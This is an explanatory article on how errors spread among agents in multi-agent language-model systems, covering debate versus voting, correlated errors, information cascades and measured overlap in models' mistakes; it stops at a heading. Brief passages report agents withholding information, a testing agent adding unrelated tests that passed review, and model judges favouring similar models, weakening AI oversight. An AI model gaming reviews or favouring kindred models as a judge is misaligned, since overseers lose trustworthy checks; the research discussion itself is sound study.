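# Peer criticism and error propagation in multi-agent AI systems

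## Agents, criticism and shared workspaces

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that work on one task and pass messages, files or results to one another. Each agent runs on a large language model. Developers build these systems to write software, analyse company accounts, sort clinical-trial records and draft scientific papers. Part of their appeal is that one agent can catch a mistake that another has missed in its own work. But an agent that reads another's output to correct it can also copy the mistakes in it, and several agents can produce the same wrong answer before they communicate.

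### What an agent is

An agent runs a language model in a loop with tools and a memory, so that it can carry out a task in many steps instead of answering a prompt once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines this loop formally. The model receives the history of the task so far and chooses an action, usually a call to a tool such as a web search or a program that runs code. The system adds the action and its result to the history, and the model chooses again. When the history becomes too long for the model to take in, the system cuts it, so an agent on a long task may have to work without its own early findings.

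Several agents may be copies of one model. A "programmer" then differs from a "critic" by the role description in its instructions, which the designers write or another model generates, as Guo, Chen and colleagues note in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024). The copies have the same knowledge and the same gaps in it, whatever their roles.

In a hypothetical case, five agents are trying to improve a model that answers science questions. The training agent adds a batch of web pages to the training data, retrains the model and reports that correct answers on a 1,000-question test rose from 710 to 750. The web pages contained 80 of the test questions with their answers, and this leak accounts for the whole gain of 4 percentage points. The old model got 40 of those 80 questions right and the new one gets all 80, while both get 670 of the other 920 right. None of the five agents knows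 about the leak.

### Four ways of connecting agents

Guo and colleagues sorted multi-agent systems into four types by who communicates with whom, and later studies adopted these types. In plain terms, they are a chain, a coordinator with workers, an open discussion and a shared workspace.

In a chain, each agent hands its output to the next. The training agent passes its result to an agent that writes it up, and the write-up goes to an agent that plans the next experiment. By then only "4 points" may remain, with no mention of the web pages. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the layouts of 851 recorded runs with the failures that earlier researchers had marked in them. The typical failures in chains were agents withholding information that a later stage needed or ignoring what they had received.

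*InconLens* (2026) describes a coordinator that splits the request into parts, assigns them to workers, follows their progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a virtual laboratory that James Zou of Stanford University built on this plan, with a "professor" agent in charge of "student" agents and a critic that looks for mistakes in everyone's work. Because everything goes through the coordinator, it can stop an error or pass it to the whole team. If it accepts the 4 points, all the workers receive them in their instructions. Liu and colleagues found that checking failures were typical of this arrangement, as the coordinator's standard for finished work drifted from what the workers were doing.

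In an open discussion, agents address one another directly. The best-known form is debate, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure, mostly using three copies of one model and two rounds. It reported that debate got 81.8 per cent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67.0 per cent for a single agent and 69.0 per cent for a majority vote, which takes the most common of several independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that voting alone accounts for most of the gains attributed to debate.

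A shared workspace is a common store of claims, messages, code, data and results that several agents read and write, so they need not address each other directly. The version that *Proxifield* (2026) uses for comparison has no coordinator; every agent adds its own updates and reads all updates in the store. Computer scientists in the 1980s called this design a blackboard, after a group of experts who stand around one and add what they can. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt it for language models. A control unit reads the board and picks the agents for the next round, each of these agents takes the whole board as its prompt, and the cycle repeats up to four times. The standing agents include a critic, which points out errors on the board, and a cleaner, which removes messages it judges useless or redundant. Removing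 messages shortens the board but could also delete a caveat that is needed later.

In the invented case, the training agent posts its claim to such a store along with the code, the data and the score table. This is the only one of the four layouts designed to give every agent access to all the material needed to find the leak. Whether agents examine that material depends largely on admission, the decision to let a claim into the store as something others may rely on, and on provenance, the record of where a claim came from and which evidence and earlier claims it rests on. If an entry reads "new data adds 4 points" and has no link to the web pages, the next agent may build on it without checking it. Liu and colleagues describe a related failure in this layout, in which context accumulates and later readers reinterpret what earlier agents meant without saying so.

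Their findings need some caution because the 851 runs included no open discussions. The evidence for the typical failure in open discussions (confusion over roles, or agents waiting for each other) comes from supplementary runs, many of them with deliberately inserted faults. Each layout also tends to be used with a particular software framework, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Liu and colleagues therefore produced 408 further runs using one framework for all four layouts, and report that the patterns stayed broadly the same.

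Kim and colleagues tried to measure how a team's layout affects errors, giving every team the same tasks, tools and computing budget. They report that teams whose members never communicated amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text of the run records. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The system joined together the outputs of the teams without communication and took no vote, so the result is not evidence against voting. The best layout also varied by task. Coordinated teams beat a single agent by 80.8 per cent on financial analysis but scored half as much as a single agent on a planning task in a crafting game.

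### Critique and uptake

A critique is a message that names a specific fault in another agent's answer, reasoning or evidence, such as "Nobody has checked whether the new web pages contain test questions". "This looks doubtful" is too vague to count. Uptake is a change that the criticised agent makes to its work because of a critique. A critique does not always lead to uptake. In a run that Liu and colleagues present, agents were building a file-transfer tool, and the reviewing agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The testing agent instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares a number, and these were accepted as correct in the next review.

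Agents can also switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose four of the five agents wrongly accept the 4 points initially, and the fifth doubts them but gives way during the discussion. The correction rate, the share of wrong agents that become right after an exchange, is then zero out of four. The corruption rate, the share of right agents that become wrong, is one out of one. Someone who saw only the final count of five to none would not know that the discussion had removed the group's only correct view.

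### Three routes to a shared error

A shared error is the same wrong answer or faulty step in the work of two or more agents, whatever the cause. The remedy depends on the cause.

Models trained on much the same text can acquire the same misconceptions even if they never interact. Error correlation measures how far agents' mistakes coincide beyond what their separate accuracies would produce by chance. If two models each fail on 20 per cent of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail on about 4 per cent. A joint failure rate of 15 per cent would suggest a common cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of overlap in real models, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found it on questions of Colombian law.

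Agents can also copy a mistake from a peer, which is error propagation in the strict sense. Du and colleagues reported that their agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and that prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Zou similarly told Science News that even when all the agents know which of them is the expert, they seek a compromise instead of deferring to it.

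The remaining route is a shared faulty input, tool or test. The agents may come from different developers and never exchange a message, and each may reason correctly from what it has. With the leaked test, for example, five unrelated agents working separately would all measure 4 points.

A researcher can tell the routes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the error disappears when the agents run on different models, similar training is the likely source. If it disappears when the agents work in isolation, they were copying. If it persists through both changes but disappears with a new test or data file, it came from the material. In practice the routes combine. An agent that never opened the test file can copy the 4 points from the workspace, and the copied figure then appears alongside the measured ones as if it had also been measured.

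### Four checks on one claim

The five agents could start with a vote. Each reads the report and the score table, and all five accept the claim. Their agreement shows how convincing the report is to agents of this kind, but it provides no information about the leak because they all relied on the same table. Voting does help against independent errors. If each agent had calculated the accuracy separately and one had misplaced a digit, the other four would have outvoted it.

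A critique of the text can get further. A capable critic may notice that the training data came from the open web and rightly ask whether it overlaps with the test, but the question can't be answered by criticism alone. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) stress in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* that a critic can see that a claim seems unsupported, but finding out whether an experiment was run correctly requires checking data, code, formal proofs or experimental outcomes. They warn that when a system confuses criticism with this kind of checking, its prose becomes more polished but its central claims become no truer.

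There is good evidence that reading a paper can fail to reveal any of its errors. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of leakage and similar pitfalls that affected 329 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers claimed that complex machine-learning models beat much older statistical ones. All of those claims failed because of leakage, and a reader could not have caught any of the errors from the papers alone.

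The value of the critique therefore depends on how the training agent responds. The agent might add a sentence of caution to its report and leave the 4 points unchanged, or it might search the training data for the test questions and find the 80 that appear there. A short program can do that search. It would be a simple verifier, a program that mechanically checks whether a submitted answer, construction or proof meets a stated condition. Here the condition is that no test question occurs in the training data. A search for identical wording would miss paraphrased questions.

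Next, an agent reruns the same code on the same data and gets 710 and 750 again, the same false 4 points. This is a reproduction, which means obtaining a reported result again from the same data, with the original code or a rewritten version. It rules out a typing error or an invented figure, and a rewritten version can also expose a bug in the original program. But the leak is in the data, so further reruns on the same data would only repeat the false result. Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter definition, calling a finding reproducible only if the analysis of the data is also correct. The 4 points would fail that standard even though the rerun matched exactly.

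Only a fresh test set can test the claim itself. An agent collects 1,000 new questions that appear nowhere in the training data and puts them to both models, and both score about 73 per cent. This is a replication, a test of the same claim on new data or by an independent method. Chance is very unlikely to hide a true gain of 4 points in a test this size. If the two models differ on about 100 of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1 point. The fresh test doesn't show why the gain vanished, since the new questions may also be of a different kind. Scoring the old test in two parts would help explain this, because 40 extra correct answers on the 80 leaked questions and none on the other 920 would show that the gain came from the leaked questions.

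Something close to this has happened. More than one research group had reported that Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, got better at mathematics even when training rewarded its answers at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. They then gave one of the Qwen2.5 models only the first 60 per cent of each problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 3.8 per cent for a comparable model from the Llama family. The Qwen model's rate on a newer problem set was zero. Finally, they generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards improved the model but random rewards brought no reliable gain.

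Generated arithmetic is a narrower subject than MATH-500, so the last experiment alone would not prove that memory explains the difference, but the completion test makes that explanation much stronger. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the apparent gain to the model adapting to the answer format. A rerun would not reveal the leak in either their study or the invented example, although the leak came before the disputed training in their study and comes with the change in the example.

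### Kinds of evidence

Research on peer criticism draws on several kinds of evidence, which answer different questions. Researchers use mathematical models to work out what votes and discussions would do if agents made errors together or copied one another in a specified way. Benchmarks measure how often real AI models make the same mistake. Controlled experiments can isolate causes. Researchers compare a discussion with a vote to find what the exchange adds, score critiques for accuracy and check whether agents act on them, plant an error to see how far it spreads, or inspect a shared memory to see what agents store and reuse.

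Reruns of published work test how many reported results can be reproduced from the original code and data, and which claims hold up under further tests. Observations of agent communities record what agents do outside laboratory tasks, but causes are harder to establish there. For example, people wrote some of the most alarming posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Case reports follow a single claim or project in detail. They can show that a particular correction or failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is.

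## What mathematical models predict about votes, discussion and shared error

### Votes with independent errors

The oldest mathematical result on group judgement is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group with an odd number of members answering a question with two possible answers. Each member has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake does not make another's more or less likely. If p is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows, but if p is below one half, its accuracy falls towards zero.

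Suppose five agents vote independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time. Exactly three are right in 30.9 per cent of cases, four in 36.0 per cent and all five in 16.8 per cent, so the majority is right in about 84 per cent. With twenty-one such agents, the majority would be right in about 97 per cent. But if five agents were each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right in about 32 per cent of cases.

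When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote by being the most common, even without a majority. Choi and colleagues proved that a large enough group will almost certainly choose the right answer even if each agent gives it far less than half the time, as long as every wrong answer is less likely. The size needed depends on the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. With four options, and probabilities of 40 per cent for the right answer and 30 per cent for the most likely wrong one, their guarantee applies only to groups of more than 400 agents. The guarantee is cautious and a smaller group may do well, but their main experiments used five agents. When a misconception is the most likely answer, adding agents makes the wrong result more certain.

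### Votes and averages with correlated errors

Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. The cost of this is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose that n agents each estimate a quantity, such as the gain from some new training data. Their estimates are equally noisy, with variance s² (the average squared distance from the mean), and the errors of any two agents have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas m independent estimates would give s²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the group is worth:

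effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. As the number of estimates grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.5 even a thousand agents are worth less than two independent ones. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 raises the value of the original ten to 3.6. But the formula covers only random error, and averaging cannot remove a shared error such as the false 4 points from the leaked test.

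The formula is only a guide for votes, since two groups with the same accuracy and pairwise correlation can differ in how often their majority vote is right. For example, five agents might independently answer a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each agent gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right and 50 per cent of the hard ones, for an average of 70 per cent. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.19 over the whole test because they cluster on the hard half. The majority vote gets 99 per cent of the easy questions right but only 50 per cent of the hard ones, or about 75 per cent overall.

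A second group of five agents could each have a 70 per cent chance of being right on every question and usually answer independently, but all give the same answer on a random 19 per cent of questions. The correlation is again 0.19, and the formula treats both groups as equivalent to about 2.8 independent agents, yet this group's vote is right 81 per cent of the time. The average correlation is therefore not enough to predict how well a vote will do. The result also depends on whether the shared errors fall on the same few questions, which researchers can check in benchmark measurements of how often different models make the same mistake.

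Role descriptions do little to help if the agents also share their evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that judged whether a text supported a claim. The agents took the roles of sceptic, advocate and expert, and debated for two rounds. All three read the same evidence, so discussion could not reveal a source that none of them had received. They could still correct one another's reading of the text, and debate helped this panel in some cases but not in others.

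### A simple model of discussion

A vote leaves the agents' answers as they are, while a discussion changes them in both directions. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round, c the correction rate among the wrong agents and d the corruption rate among the right ones. The new share is

p′ = p + c(1 − p) − dp

The share p stops changing when gains equal losses, or c(1 − p) = dp, which gives p = c/(c + d). If c and d stay constant, each round multiplies the distance between p and this value by 1 − c − d.

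| Right at the start | Correction rate | Corruption rate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 66% | 70% | 72% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 84% | 80% | 78% | 75% |

The last row has the same rates as the first, but discussion now lowers accuracy, because most agents start out right and more can be corrupted than corrected. A round raises accuracy only if c/d is greater than p/(1 − p). The correction rate must be more than 1.5 times the corruption rate at 60 per cent accuracy, and more than nine times at 90 per cent. A procedure that helps weak agents may therefore harm strong ones, even if it is equally good at telling right answers from wrong in both cases.

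### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

In practice the two rates probably depend on how many peers hold each answer. Suppose a share p of the agents are right, and every agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. A wrong agent then becomes right with probability p, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected gain, (1 − p)p, equals the expected loss, p(1 − p). Chance may move the group towards or away from the right answer, but its expected accuracy does not change.

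Choi and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The agent then counts its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and adds one unit of weight to an answer for each agent that gave it. If the agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief among those it observes, its expected belief after the update is the same as before. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues note that the model is similar to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The expected proportion of each colour never changes, but an early run of one colour can give that colour a lasting majority.

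The condition on neighbours holds when identical agents all see one another's answers, when agents work in isolation, and when identical agents form separate groups that never communicate. It can fail if each agent sees only some of the others. Choi and colleagues describe three agents in a line, each starting with a belief of 50 per cent. If only the agent at one end answers correctly, the beliefs become 50, 40 and 25 per cent. The middle agent's belief is now above the average of 38 per cent, so it will tend to fall. In their experiments, average accuracy stayed roughly constant between rounds even in a sparsely connected ring, where the theorem does not guarantee this.

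The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual agents, but the final vote can still become less accurate. In an example with five identical agents and a question with two possible answers, each agent starts with one unit of weight, 0.7 of it on the right answer, so a majority vote before discussion is right 84 per cent of the time. After one round of discussion, each agent's belief in the right answer is (0.7 + k)/6, where k is the number of agents that answered correctly. This is 95 per cent if all five were right and 45 per cent if only two were. The average over all cases is still 70 per cent, but a new vote is right only 78 per cent of the time. Because the agents' beliefs all moved in the same direction, their errors coincide more often and a vote cancels fewer of them.

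The theorem follows from the model's assumption that agents only count answers. An agent gives a lucky guess the same weight as a worked solution. If one agent shows that another has misplaced a decimal point, the demonstration adds one unit, the same as a bare answer. Real critiques may have more effect than that, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

### When debate could beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use a model in which agents interpret what they read, and reach the opposite conclusion. Each task has one true "concept", the correct way to understand it, and various wrong ones. An agent reads its peers' responses, works out how likely each response would be under every concept, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which concept is true. A response that fits the true concept much better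 than any other concept therefore has a large effect, even if only one agent gave it.

Hu and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, average accuracy rises with every round of debate and the outcome is more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. They assume that the true concept makes a correct answer more likely than any wrong concept does, and that the task is most probable under the true concept. They also assume that no agent rules out any concept completely, and that the agents' responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed. Finally, at least one agent must start with a response that fits the true concept better than any other.

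The proof in their preprint doesn't fully support this. They treat the difference between the accuracy of the initial vote and the average accuracy of the agents as minor, and as negligible once groups become large. For five independent agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the difference is 14 percentage points, and it grows towards 30 as the group gets larger. Debate would have to raise average accuracy by more than this difference for the argument to show that debate beats the vote.

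Several wrong responses can also outweigh a single good one, which is a problem for the claim that one good response is enough. Suppose that one response favours the true concept by 2 to 1, while each of four others favours the same wrong concept by 3 to 1. The update rule multiplies these ratios, giving 81 to 2 in favour of the wrong concept, so the agents' belief in the true concept would fall sharply. If the four wrong responses all came from one misconception, they would amount to a single piece of evidence and the ratio would be only 3 to 2, but the assumption of independence makes the agents count it four times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases may violate this assumption.

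Their experiments also gave mixed results. They compared debate with a vote among seven copies of a model in 22 combinations of model and test set, allowing up to ten rounds of debate. Debate scored higher in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Most differences were small relative to the margin of error. The largest gain was about 4 points, but debate reduced a Llama model's accuracy on one reasoning test set from 81.8 to 74.0 per cent. On another test set, the seven agents tended to be either all correct or all wrong by the second round.

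*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats the two theories as compatible. In its account, Choi and colleagues describe symmetrical groups in which discussion only redistributes beliefs, whereas Hu and colleagues describe groups in which at least one correct response gives the discussion a direction. But a correct response at the start does not by itself raise expected accuracy. With five agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time, at least one is right in 99.8 per cent of cases, yet under the counting rule the expected accuracy stays the same. The more important difference is that Hu and colleagues' agents can give greater weight to a response because its content fits the task. Whether language models do this reliably has to be tested experimentally.

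In Yoa and colleagues' method, a leading agent consults one peer at a time, and only when it is uncertain of its answer. They prove that the expected gain over the leader working alone is at least the product of three quantities: how often the leader is uncertain, how often the peer then provides a correct starting point, and how much this improves the leader's accuracy. If the leader is uncertain on 30 per cent of questions, the peer provides a correct starting point in half of those cases, and this improves accuracy by 20 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. However, the proof assumes that consultation does no harm on average when the peer provides nothing correct, so it does not cover the risk that the peer makes the leader less accurate in those cases.

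Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept the martingale result for identical agents and suggest two ways around it. One is to generate more answers than the debate needs and start from the most varied selection. They prove that this cannot reduce the chance of success, provided that chance never falls as the number of different answers rises. This condition can fail. If seven of ten candidate answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the most varied selection of five contains all three wrong answers and only two right ones. The right answer's share drops from 70 to 40 per cent, which would hurt agents that only count answers. Variety helps if the right answer would otherwise be missing, or if the agents can recognise it.

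The other suggestion is that agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and take their peers' confidence into account. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents are right, that each right answer carries twice the weight of a wrong one, and that agents adopt answers in proportion to their total weight. Expected accuracy then rises to 75 per cent in one round. If the wrong answers carry double weight instead, it falls to 43 per cent. Zhu and colleagues note that language models often sound confident when they are wrong, so they train the agents to report their confidence accurately and use what others report.

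### Information cascades

In the procedures above, agents form their first answers separately. But agents in a shared workspace often act one after another, and an early verdict may influence every later agent. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed this situation in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

Suppose agents take turns accepting or rejecting a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each runs a private test that is right two times in three, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. The first agent follows its own test. If the second agent's test contradicts the first verdict, the evidence is balanced, and we assume the agent follows its own test. The first two verdicts therefore reveal both test results.

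If those verdicts agree, the third agent has two results in one direction and at most one in the other, so it should go along with the first two whatever its own test shows. Its verdict then adds no new information, which leaves the fourth agent and every later one in the same position. This is called an information cascade. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

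The probability that two tests are both right is 4/9, and that both are wrong 1/9, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong verdict. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's version, an undecided agent tosses a coin, which raises the proportion to two in seven. If undecided agents instead follow their own tests, a cascade has begun by the tenth agent in 98 per cent of cases, and later agents add nothing to the group's accuracy. By contrast, if 101 agents each voted according to their own test, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

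A cascade can form even when every agent reasons correctly from what it sees and none is inclined to agree with the others. The information is lost because agents pass on verdicts without the evidence. The three economists stressed that this also makes a cascade fragile, because the whole sequence rests on a net lead of two tests, which together give odds of only 4 to 1. An agent whose test is right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1 and should trust its own result. If the others know how good that test was, the next agent should follow it too. But if the workspace records only "accept" or "reject", the better test looks like one dissenting vote among many. Provenance therefore affects both whether a cascade forms and whether it can be reversed.

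### Communication networks

Agents can also decide which evidence the group will collect next. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated researchers who choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. In each round they use whichever method they think is better, share the results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Only those who use the new method produce evidence about it.

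Early bad luck can end research into a better method. If a new method succeeds in 55 per cent of trials and the old one in 50 per cent, ten trials of the new method have about a one-in-four chance of producing four successes or fewer. If everyone in a community sees every result, such a run may persuade all the researchers to abandon the new method, and then nobody will generate the data that could correct the mistake. If researchers sit in a ring and hear only from their immediate neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly and some researchers are likely to continue testing. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities were more likely to settle on the better method but took longer to do so.

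Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran this kind of model with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helped only when the question was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and little difference between the two methods. Under other settings the advantage shrank or disappeared, probably because, by the calculation above, the better method has less than a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding less than half the time when each test has 1,000 trials instead of ten. Their findings weaken the case for restricting communication as a general rule. Restricting it may help AI agents that share the results of small, noisy experiments, but probably not those that can easily run large tests.

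In Zollman's model, researchers share accurate data, but the community suffers when they all stop experimenting at the same time. In a cascade, the evidence exists but remains private. Sharing the underlying tests would prevent the cascade, whereas in Zollman's model it can make early agreement more likely. Instead of limiting communication, a system could require some agents to keep testing an unpopular option.

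### Conditions for effective criticism

None of these models contains a critique in the full sense. Most fully in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions a community must meet for criticism to improve its knowledge. It must have recognised public venues for criticism. It must take up that criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response. It must have public standards for judging theories and objections. Intellectual authority must also be equal in a tempered sense, meaning that expertise may count but power or status cannot decide whose view prevails.

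Longino's uptake is a property of the whole community, and it does not require an author to accept every objection, since answering a critic with good evidence is also a proper response. In the example of the leaked test, the workspace would need a place to attach the question about overlap with the training data, a rule that training data must not contain test questions, and some obligation on the training agent to reply. The question should carry the same weight whether the coordinator or a junior agent asked it. In the simple model, the correction rate stays near zero if there is a venue but no uptake. If there is uptake but no standards, the corruption rate may rise along with the correction rate, because agents then yield to bad objections as readily as to good ones.

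Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws on Longino, Zollman and research on cooperation to propose seven principles for communities of AI agents. Two of them concern the problems described here. To keep reviews independent, Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Reviewers would record their assessments before seeing anyone else's, which would prevent a cascade among them, and a record of which model produced each contribution would help identify correlated errors. To encourage criticism and correction, the community would treat publication as a provisional judgement, reward replications and substantive challenges alongside new research, and link each correction to later work that depends on the disputed finding.

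Under other principles, operators would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submitting papers, and independent appeals could overturn an editor's decision. Törnberg expects such rules to create problems, including superficial reviews written to earn credits, collusion between operators, and promotion systems that reward conformity. The article cites Zollman on the danger of premature agreement but does not discuss Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's finding that this danger arises in a narrower range of conditions.

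Törnberg has applied five of the principles in MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous research agents with a public log of its decisions, and declares a competing interest as its designer and operator. The article reports no results from MoltJournal. It proposes experiments that would place matched populations of agents under different rules, such as independent assessment or joint deliberation, and measure how well they handle tasks such as assessing manuscripts with known errors. Until someone runs these experiments, the principles remain hypotheses carried over from human institutions.

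### Limits of the models

The models take correlation, correction and corruption as given, so they cannot supply the values for real agents. Researchers also cannot work out those values from a group's accuracy alone. A rise from 60 to 66 per cent fits both a correction rate of 0.3 with a corruption rate of 0.1 and a correction rate of 0.15 with no corruption. Designers should protect right answers in the first case and look for better criticism in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to record each agent's answer before and after the exchange.

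Constant rates are a simplification too. An agent may resist one dissenting peer but yield to three, or accept corrections in arithmetic but not in law. The models also treat each answer as either right or wrong, but a research claim can have a sound method, a faulty dataset and a conclusion that is true for other reasons. Most importantly, only Zollman's model and the cascade model let agents gather their own evidence, and in neither do the agents check whether the test itself is sound. The agents in the leaked-test example could report honestly and update as Bayesians, as the models assume, and still agree on the false 4 points.

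## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate programmers write the same program and letting the versions vote, which works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as often as independence would predict, and eight failed together on two inputs.

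In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced the failures to faults in the code. Some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that showed up on the same difficult inputs. Language models can also fail on the same questions, either because they share a misconception or because each finds the questions hard for a different reason.

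### How to measure overlap

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. If a question has four options, two wrong models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will match one time in three.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a broader measure called correlated wrong-answer agreement. It is the number of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer, divided by the number that at least one of them got wrong. The result is low if the models fail on different questions or give different wrong answers to the same questions.

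For numerical answers, researchers calculate each model's signed error on every question, then the correlation between two models' errors. For multiple-choice questions, they can do the same by scoring a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, but this ignores which wrong option each model chose.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 30 wrong. They are both wrong on 15 and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those.

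| Measure | This pair | Equally accurate pair with unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 9 of 15, or 60% | 3 of 9, or 33% |
| Correlated wrong-answer agreement | 9 of 45, or 20% | 3 of 51, or 6% |
| Correlation of right and wrong answers | 0.29 | 0 |

The same pair of models therefore scores 60 per cent, 20 per cent or 0.29 depending on the measure, so figures from studies that use different measures are not comparable. Whether models give the same wrong answer matters in a vote, because the right answer can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. It also matters in a review, because a reviewer with a different wrong answer still disagrees, which gives someone a reason to check.

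### Multiple-choice questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* contains the largest of these measurements. It uses published answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public rankings of models, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford University's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance, which is lower because most of those questions had ten options.

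Pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared architecture, which only the Hugging Face data recorded, added about 8 points. According to the regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors more often than an average pair, by 13 or 14 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face.

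Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, adjusts for the agreement expected by chance from two models' accuracies. It treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes how this can happen when a judge marks answers against its own. The judge accepts every wrong answer it shares, so it overrates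 weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their right answers as wrong when its own answers are wrong.

More recent models also make some of the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 67 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 71 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 50 per cent for Opus 4.7. These percentages are based on only 12 to 15 questions each, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

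### Forecasts and estimates

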